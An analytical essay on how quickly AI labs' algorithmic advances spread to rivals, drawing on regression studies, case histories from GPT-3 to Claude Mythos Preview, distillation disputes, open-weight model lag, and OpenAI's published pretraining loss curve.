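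Nvidia's Minitron 4B raises the same difficulty. Nvidia made it by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The listed compute, 10^21.4 FLOP, corresponds to training a four-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, so it covers only the training done after the parts were removed. A company reproducing the result from scratch would also have to train the larger model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its training data, but doesn't settle the question. Leaving out the larger model's compute makes Nvidia's methods look more efficient than they are.

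The baseline has a similar weakness. Most of the data comes from 770 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which descend from only 211 base models, and each fine-tuned version is assigned its base model's token count. Many entries from small developers are probably versions of models that Meta, Alibaba or another large company trained. If so, a 5x multiplier for Meta partly compares Meta with people who modified Meta's own models.

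These multipliers are therefore poor estimates of the public gap. Small developers also don't represent the best published methods, which could include DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Read literally, the table ranks OpenAI and Anthropic behind several companies that release their models' weights, which would mean the best private methods were worse than the public ones.

### Sudden advances

The regression gives each developer one value of ν for the entire period. Suppose a company releases two models, discovers a tenfold improvement that it keeps secret, and releases two more. The regression would assign it the average of the logarithms, or about 3.2x. The two earlier models would look 3.2x worse than the company's average and the two later ones 3.2x better. The regression would include these differences in ε, along with the effects of fine-tuning choices and errors in compute estimates.

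Mertens and colleagues recognise that ε includes changes in a developer's efficiency over time. They had too few models per company to let ν vary, so their results can't show whether any single developer had a break in its trend.

They did have enough data to test whether β, the effect of compute, changed over time. It should rise if newer methods gain more from large amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale-dependent methods suggests. β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but this increase of 0.16 was smaller than its standard error of 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance.

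### Anthropic's contrary account

Mertens and colleagues expect that no company or country can stay ahead at the frontier without access to rapidly growing compute, and that progress may slow if that growth ends. Kaplan took almost the opposite view of recent years, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

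Anthropic knows how much compute it uses, while the MIT researchers had to rely on outside guesses. But 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each Claude model used or how much each one contributed. Nobody outside the company can therefore repeat the calculation.

Much of the disagreement could come from the period studied. The MIT sample ends in March 2025 and excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data did not include the compute these models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added them, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, though compute remained the main factor. Reasoning models have since become standard. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, which roughly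 coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that new post-training techniques can cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance by about a factor of ten. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can get an equally good model by spending $20 million and $2 million. This helps explain why GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 even though it probably used less training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, even though the largest training runs grew much faster.

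The choice of measure also matters. GPT-4.5 was the best model in the MIT data, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's AECI, compared with 149 for OpenAI's o3, according to 机器之心. An analyst who treats GPT-4.5 as the frontier model of early 2025 will find an enormous increase in compute. Using o3 instead gives a much smaller increase and a better model. MMLU-Pro also rewards knowledge gained in pretraining, whereas the AECI combines many benchmarks and so can show more of the gains from reinforcement learning.

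The two accounts are closer on what a company needs to lead. Kaplan also thinks that research depends heavily on compute, and the regression leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, although the final training run for its flagship model got smaller. A company might need a great deal of compute to discover methods that let it train its final model using much less.

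Compute may have been the largest single source of progress at the frontier in 2023 and 2024, but the MIT data don't support a share as precise as 80 to 90%. Anthropic's account is more plausible for 2025 and 2026, at least for Anthropic itself.

### Models of how smaller developers catch up

Whether progress is shared also matters for forecasts about developers on small budgets. In their July 2026 paper, Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, which increases its spending on training every year, with a "meek" one whose budget stays fixed. If both start with effective compute C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is:

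gap = k[(a × h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − k[(s × a × h)^t × C₀]^(−α)

Here a is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, h is the gain from cheaper hardware, and s is the growth in the frontier developer's spending. The constants k and α describe how loss falls with effective compute. Because a appears in both terms, each developer benefits equally from every advance. The gap between them widens at first, then shrinks towards zero as both have less loss left to remove.

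Fogelson and colleagues call the shared rate a simplification, and cite the MIT study as a reason to think that companies can keep some advances to themselves. They argue that the gap in a bounded measure such as loss still closes eventually, as long as shared progress never stops completely. This is correct, but secrecy can greatly delay it. The table shows the gap as a percentage of the removable loss at the start, assuming that α is 0.15 and that each year hardware improves 1.4x, the frontier developer's spending grows 3.5x and its methods improve 3x.

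| Yearly gain from methods for the meek developer | Largest gap | When it occurs | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, all progress shared | 23% | 3.3 years | 10% |
| 1.5x, half the yearly factor | 44% | 4.4 years | 31% |

The gap between developers may never close on measures without an upper limit, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, even when all progress is shared. Scale-dependent methods also favour the developer with more compute, and Fogelson and colleagues treat these methods as equivalent to faster growth in that developer's spending.

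## How long past technical leads lasted

Individual cases can show how long an advantage lasted because they include dates for when the leader had something new, when outsiders learned of it and when a rival matched it. A regression that gives each developer one efficiency figure for several years can't show this. Even in individual cases, the time a rival takes to catch up only partly reflects how long the knowledge took to spread. The rival may know exactly what to do but lack the chips, or doubt that the project is worth the money.

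### GPT-3 and its replications

OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper's publication. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and released an equally good model, OPT-175B, 23 months after publication.

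Cottier found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable. Some DeepMind researchers were building larger language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and GPT-3 gave the company more reason to do so. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

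Compute was the main obstacle for developers with fewer resources, followed by a shortage of people who had trained models at that scale. The final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips were up to six times more efficient, which could explain most of that sevenfold difference, so a developer who waited two years could train a similar model much more cheaply without learning any secrets. Money could also replace some expertise. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $10 million for compute needed only about four people with two years' experience of training large models, whereas one with $2 million needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

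Meta's 23 months are weak evidence about how long a secret lasts, since most of the recipe was public from the start. DeepMind's seven months are more informative, but outsiders couldn't have measured them at the time because DeepMind did not reveal Gopher until December 2021. For a year, it had a better model than GPT-3 without the public knowing.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, and that some of its researchers were excited because the system could solve grade-school mathematics problems. The following July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, and that the model's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI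 did not publish the details of the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, it released R1 with open weights and a paper. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

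The match was less complete on the ECI, Epoch AI's broader measure of capability. OpenAI's o1 scores about 143, and the updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scores only about 142. OpenAI had already announced o3, which scores about 147, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. Google passed o1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, more than six months after o1-preview came out.

Missing knowledge probably explains more of the delay here than in the GPT-3 case. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its V3 base model into R1 at about $294,000, which many companies could have afforded. The R1 paper described a fairly simple method that rewarded correct final answers. It also reported failed attempts at two more elaborate approaches, grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, which many academics had spent 2024 on. DeepSeek had published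 its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so other developers already had access to it, but they didn't know that a simple version would work this well on a strong enough base model. DeepSeek also needed such a model and didn't finish training V3 until December 2024, so waiting for it may account for part of the four-month delay.

The date of OpenAI's private discovery is less certain. If Q* already used the essential method in November 2023, OpenAI had it for about 14 months before a rival matched o1. But a system that can solve school mathematics is much less capable than o1, and OpenAI may have found important parts of the method in 2024.

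### Google's pretraining advantage with Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The Information reported that the model was so good because Google had improved its pretraining, an area where OpenAI had recently struggled. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told researchers to expect "rough vibes". Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. Google has not disclosed when it made these improvements.

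In Epoch AI's table of scores, Gemini 3 Pro has 153.5 points, nearly four more than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days before Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which has 153.7 points, on 11 December. On this measure, Google's lead over OpenAI lasted 23 days.

That estimate is too short for the pretraining advantage. A company with weaker pretraining can reach the same score through better reinforcement learning, and an index of finished models can't separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster only in early 2026, according to the measurements in the next section. The advantage therefore probably lasted months, but no outsider has compared the two companies' base models on the same text.

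OpenAI had money, many chips and strong reasons to catch up, so it plausibly lacked some know-how. Knowing that Google had succeeded would have done little to help OpenAI fix a training run that had gone wrong for unknown reasons. But Google also designs its own chips and has more computing capacity than most rivals, and the public evidence doesn't show how much of its improvement came from a larger training run.

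### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. It kept the model from the general public because of the model's skill at hacking. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which some commentators argued was just as good.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the wrong version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The paper combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit software weaknesses, into one index. GPT-5.5 was very close to an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic had finished improving the model. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about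 three months ahead (one to five months).

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports tests of both models. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. Both models still far exceeded AISI's earlier trend. Anthropic and OpenAI made these gains within weeks of each other, so some of Anthropic's apparent lead over the trend was progress that OpenAI had also made.

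The date when a rival caught up depends on the measure. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*). By 21 August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, treated the choice between GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release model of the Mythos class, as debatable. If GPT-5.6 caught up, Anthropic's general lead lasted between two and a half and four and a half months from the April announcement. By late November, OpenAI led on at least one broad benchmark, which covers 11 fields from chip design to cybersecurity. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on it, although they considered the model bad at software engineering.

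Anthropic has not explained which methods improved Mythos Preview or how much compute it used. The delay could be due to a secret technique, a larger training run or a decision to concentrate on code.

### Matching a product and learning a method

| | GPT-3 | Reasoning models | Gemini 3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader had it privately | probably October 2019 | early form by November 2023 | date undisclosed | before April 2026 |
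| Outsiders learned of it | May 2020 | September 2024 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Rival matched it | December 2020 (Gopher) | January 2025 (R1) | December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | June to August 2026 (GPT-5.6) |
| Time from disclosure to match | 7 months | 4 months | 23 days, on overall capability | 2.5 to 4.5 months |
| Time from private possession to match | about 14 months | up to 14 months | unknown | unknown |
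| Role of missing knowledge | large for DeepMind, small for Meta | large | plausible, unmeasured | unknown |

GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's Gemini 3, and GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have worked out what its rival had done, repeated it in a new pretraining run and released the result that quickly. It must have done most of the work on both models before it saw the rival product, although competition may have hurried the releases. Short intervals like these are mostly evidence that companies progress in parallel. They don't show that a method spread between companies in a few weeks, and GPT-5.2 may have reached Gemini 3's level by a different route.

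### What DeepSeek-V3 revealed

Open releases show methods more directly. DeepSeek's V3 paper showed that a company with limited access to advanced chips could train a model close to the American frontier with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 was better than GPT-4, which took about six times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

Specialists disagreed about how surprising this was. If Amodei was right that V3 fit the existing trend, the best American companies already had methods that were similarly efficient or better, and DeepSeek had published something close to what they knew. For people who had assumed that private methods were far ahead of public ones, V3 was evidence that the gap was small.

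The eightfold saving over Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Amodei expected (fourfold from progress, twofold from V3's lower quality) allows a rough estimate of that gap. If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek's reported $6 million was only five times cheaper, so the efficiency of its published methods was behind the trend by a factor of:

8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

The gap is 2.4x if Sonnet cost $20 million and 1.2x if it cost $40 million. These figures suggest a small public gap in December 2024, but the result depends heavily on Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year. If private methods had improved tenfold a year, the expected saving would be 20x and the gap 4x. The calculation also uses money in place of training compute and compares V3 with an industry trend, which the best private methods may have exceeded.

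The price of R1 attracted even more attention. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis finding that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. This is poor evidence that R1's methods were 30 times as efficient, because customers saw only the price OpenAI charged for o1, which included whatever profit OpenAI chose to take.

### What gpt-oss revealed

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Outsiders could now read the architecture of a recent OpenAI model from the downloaded files. Raschka compared it with Alibaba's Qwen3 and found the two very similar. Nearly all the components were already in the public literature. OpenAI's model was wider and shallower than Qwen3, and had fewer but larger experts in its mixture-of-experts layers. Raschka suspected that most gains of one developer over another came from data and training,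 and suggested that designs are similar partly because staff move between companies.

If OpenAI's best models use an architecture similar to that of gpt-oss, architecture explains little of the public gap. But a company that plans to publish a model has good reason to build it from parts its rivals already know, so OpenAI could still have a better private design.

Its performance is also hard to interpret. The table lists Epoch AI's figures for three models released within two weeks of each other.

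| Model | Release date | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 145.8 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 140.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (speculative) | 150.0 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss with almost the same compute, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It is more likely that OpenAI left out some of its best methods or had other priorities than that its methods were worse than Alibaba's. Gpt-oss is much cheaper to run because it uses about five billion parameters for each token, compared with Qwen3's 22 billion.

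GPT-5 scored nine points higher than gpt-oss, but the gap doesn't measure what OpenAI held back, because GPT-5 may have used 13 times as much compute. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the free model weaker than the one it was about to sell.

A model's parameters reveal much less about its training than about its architecture. The data, the optimiser and the reinforcement learning tasks all affect the parameters, but a reader can't reconstruct the training process from them. OpenAI said it had trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, but did not publish the details. A company whose advantage lies in its data or tasks can therefore release a model's parameters while revealing very little about how it made the model.

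### How methods spread

Employees who change companies take their knowledge with them. Tom Brown and Ben Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021, along with Amodei, Kaplan and other people who had worked on the model. By the end of that year, Anthropic had published research on its own 52-billion-parameter language model. Its founders knew what had worked without having to infer it from the paper, and they also knew what had failed. The outcome of xAI's suit against OpenAI suggests that courts will do little to stop such transfers.

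People who have never worked at the leading company can learn its methods from papers. EleutherAI, a research collective, based its settings for GPT-NeoX-20B on those in the GPT-3 paper because it couldn't afford to search for its own. This saved some experiments but did not provide the compute needed for training, and EleutherAI never trained a model of GPT-3's full size. Cottier describes a cascade in which published datasets, software and smaller models each make it easier to reproduce a model that its developer has kept private.

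Some information leaks. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the details of GPT-4, four months after OpenAI had withheld them. It described a mixture-of-experts model that used about 280 billion parameters per token and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. With the usual formula this comes to:

C ≈ 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI has never confirmed these numbers, but they agree with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. Such a leak gives rivals the general design and helps analysts estimate C more accurately. It doesn't include the data or the many small decisions behind a successful run.

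Companies also make the same discovery independently. Moonshot announced its Kimi k1.5 reasoning model on the day DeepSeek released R1, and both companies had concluded that simple reinforcement learning worked without step-by-step grading or tree search. Neither could have copied the other's paper, although both had seen from o1 that the general approach worked. But Cottier does not think independent discovery played a significant part in the GPT-3 case.

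Secrecy is least effective at preventing rediscovery when rivals know that a method works. OpenAI could keep its training recipe private, but it could not sell o1 without revealing that reinforcement learning could make a model reason much better. Rivals could then justify spending months trying to work out the recipe, which might otherwise have seemed a waste of computing power.

### Why distillation does not transfer the method

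In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reported distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. It trained them to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with R1's worked answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6% of a set of competition problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, the method it had used for R1. That model solved only 47.0%.

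The smaller model had learned to write out a solution, check it and try again. Its developers needed only the stronger model's answers. They didn't need to know how to choose reinforcement learning tasks, keep the training stable or build a base model as strong as V3. A developer can therefore narrow a gap in capability very quickly without learning the methods behind the stronger model. If that model disappeared, the imitator wouldn't know how to build its successor.

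American developers complained repeatedly about this practice in 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American models. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

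Anthropic knows what its own systems recorded, but outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to the three companies, and it was also campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It also didn't show how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. DeepSeek's share looks tiny beside the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to pretrain V3, but post-training needs far less data, and the R1 example shows that 800,000 good answers can change a model a great deal. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. If so, DeepSeek would be using Claude as part of its own reinforcement learning, which is more than copying text but still wouldn't reveal how Anthropic had trained Claude to judge well.

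A developer can make distillation harder by restricting access. Only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview in its first two months, so rivals had little opportunity to train on its outputs before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

### How far open-weight models lag

The gap between open-weight and closed models is the most regularly updated measure of diffusion. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 at four months for the period since January. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, covers only cybersecurity and places the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

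Estimates of the lag vary with the test. In mid-2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions but four to six months behind on public ones, probably because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The gap can also seem larger or smaller depending on the unit. Epoch AI's estimate of four months corresponds to eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

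*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains a similar calculation. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a level that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how old GLM-5.2's level of capability was, not how long Z.ai would need to reach 60.

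Test scores can make the gap look even larger. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models. One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a complete working attack. A model only a few months behind can fail most such tasks if the leading models have just learned to do them.

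None of these figures measures the public gap, because they compare effective compute, A × C, rather than A alone. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. Open developers with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would be a year behind, and the public gap would be 1x. Open developers with equal compute but methods a tenth as efficient would also be a year behind, but the gap would be 10x. In both examples, distillation could shorten the lag to a few months without changing how efficient anyone's methods are.

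The compute figures suggest that unequal compute explains a large part of the real lag. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier and probably used about 11 times as much compute. This result would be hard to explain if open developers' methods were years behind. It doesn't establish that Moonshot had better methods than OpenAI, since Moonshot may have learned from closed models' outputs and the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

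The lag also doesn't measure one company's lead over its nearest rival. If OpenAI and Anthropic had equally efficient methods and every open developer was six months behind them, the lead of one over the other would be 1x, meaning no lead at all. Releasing weights is also different from publishing methods. A company can release a model and say almost nothing about its training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or publish a useful method without releasing a model.

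Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer jumped ahead, and others then identified and reproduced its main advances, sometimes with the help of distillation. They calculate that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Three eras are very few for a trend. The leader has also usually improved on its first model by the time others match it, as OpenAI had done with o3 before R1 appeared.

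### The range of lags and the missing cases

In the four cases, a rival matched the leader's product between three weeks and seven months after outsiders learned of it. Including the time before outsiders knew about the product, the lead lasted about 14 months for GPT-3 and perhaps as long for reasoning models. These times correspond to the following differences in efficiency at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year.

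| Time behind | Difference in efficiency at 4x a year |
|---|---|
| 23 days | 1.1x |
| 4 months | 1.6x |
| 7 months | 2.2x |
| 14 months | 5x |

These are illustrations, since they assume that methods accounted for the whole gap and that the follower was on the same path as the leader. If some of the gap came from differences in compute, the true lead in methods was smaller. But a rival that matched a product through distillation or a larger training run might have been further behind in methods than the dates suggest.

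The GPT-3 case may also be a poor guide to current practice because OpenAI published most of the method. In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers would become more closed, and they have. Rivals today get less help from papers, but they have more compute, a larger pool of experienced staff to hire from and a much better idea of what is worth trying.

The bigger difficulty is that customers and rivals noticed all four leads, because each gave the leader a model that could do something new or score much higher. They might not notice a method that only made training three times cheaper, and rivals would then not know there was anything to match. The company could sell an ordinary model at an ordinary price and spend the saving on more experiments or keep it as profit.

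Studying only known cases makes diffusion look faster than it is. Suppose companies make ten important discoveries in a year. Rivals match six of them within six months, and the other four stay secret for at least three years. A historian writing two years later could study only the six and would conclude that technical leads last six months or less. The bias may be small if companies usually rediscover one another's methods, but we can't tell from the known cases how many are missing.

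## Measurements from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's own measurements can reveal efficiency gains that customers and rivals never noticed. Frontier developers almost never published such measurements before November 2026. That month, METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic, and OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own models' pretraining losses on 4 December. The figures indicate that both companies progressed faster in 2026 than before. They provide much less evidence about why, and they can't be used to compare either company's methods with published ones.

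### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI tested every base model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Since the loss is an average of negative logarithms, a reader can turn it back into a probability:

typical probability of the correct token = e^(−L)

"Typical" here means the geometric mean over all the tokens in the sample.

| Base model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
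| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The first two losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the others from 机器之心. OpenAI associates these small differences in loss with large changes in ability. According to overfeed.news, the company says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that it expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

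Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. These figures imply that GPT-6.2 Astra could compress OpenAI's code into about 77% of the space GPT-3.5 would need.

Nearly all of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, excluding the unreleased model, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast, though the second line covers only about nine months. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

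### What a lower loss can mean

A company can lower its loss with better methods or with more compute, and the curve looks the same either way. The usual scaling law gives the loss as L = L₀ + kC^(−α) for one fixed set of methods. With improving methods, effective compute takes the place of C:

L = L₀ + k(A × C)^(−α)

L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes. Doubling A has the same effect on L as doubling C, so a reader who knows only L can't tell which changed.

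The formula also shows why the acceleration is surprising. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, then:

yearly fall in loss ≈ α × ln(g) × (L − L₀)

As L approaches L₀, the last factor shrinks, so steady growth in effective compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. A sevenfold speed-up therefore needs a very large rise in g. The size of that rise depends on L₀, which outsiders don't know. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as a weakness of the measure.

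The next table uses α = 0.15, the value implied by the Chinchilla relation, and a loss of 0.91 before the break and 0.835 after it.

| Assumed L₀ | Growth in effective compute per year before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2x | 3.5x |
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 7x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 22x |
| 0.6 | 1.6x | 84x |

The range in the right-hand column is too wide to be of much use. Choosing a floor of 0.5 gives 22-fold annual growth in OpenAI's effective compute, while choosing zero gives a rate that looks quite ordinary.

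The estimates in the column for the earlier period are more consistent but oddly low. Growth of 1.2x to 1.6x a year, which includes any growth in compute, is less than most estimates of algorithmic progress alone. OpenAI's pretraining methods may have improved very little in those years, or the company may have used better methods to train its base models with less compute, which would have made them cheaper to build and, if they were smaller, cheaper to run. If the methods behind GPT-5.2 were ten times as efficient as GPT-4's (a tenfold gain in A) and OpenAI used a tenth of the compute, the two models' losses would match.

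GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. Epoch AI's hardware figures suggest that it took 6 to 27 times as much compute as GPT-4, which should have lowered the loss to between 0.75 and 0.81, assuming a floor of 0.5 and no better methods. GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. The training run may have gone badly. Another possible explanation is that loss on OpenAI's code responds to compute much more weakly than the Chinchilla relation implies, but this is less plausible because the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra would then have needed thousands of times as much effective compute within a year.

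### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The LessWrong user gw offers a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research progress coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph. gw dates the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra to five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the ordinary human research it had accumulated, and then do one or more larger runs on chips it had not previously been able to use well.

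gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it. If gw is right, the graph records when OpenAI put its improvements into a released model and says little about when it found them. Spreading the whole fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra evenly over the 44 months between them gives about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice the rate METR found before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. The hidden progress would have been fairly smooth, and the public gap would have grown for two years while OpenAI's released models showed almost nothing.

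In this account, larger runs must have caused part of the fall. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Roughly three quarters of the fall since GPT-5.2 therefore came after April, when Spud already existed. Some of that could come from more of the research backlog, but gw's "compute overhang" is at least as natural an explanation, and any part of the fall it explains isn't algorithmic progress.

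AI systems may also have sped up the research. Pachocki thinks training algorithms could see a burst of breakthroughs as early as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. But AI help does not explain the start of the acceleration well, because a model that OpenAI released in February or March 2026 would have used methods chosen some months before, probably in 2025, when AI agents were less capable. The LessWrong user dprkay guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that improvements in pretraining take three to six months to show up. AI help could have mattered much more for the models of late 2026.

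The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. A small sample makes every measured loss less certain, but it matters less for the differences between models, because they were all tested on the same tokens and an unusually difficult file would have raised all their losses.

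A more specific worry is that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards. For example, if one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, its total loss is 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 1.00. An uncorrected switch would therefore have made GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were, and OpenAI's progress before 2026 would look too slow. But the switch happened in 2024, so it couldn't by itself have produced the steep fall two years later.

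Training choices can also affect the measure. If OpenAI put more code into its training mixture in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions several other choices that can change the loss without weakening the finished model, such as how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training. Kaplan was warning that companies could use these choices to get around a limit on loss, but the same choices could also shift a curve unintentionally.

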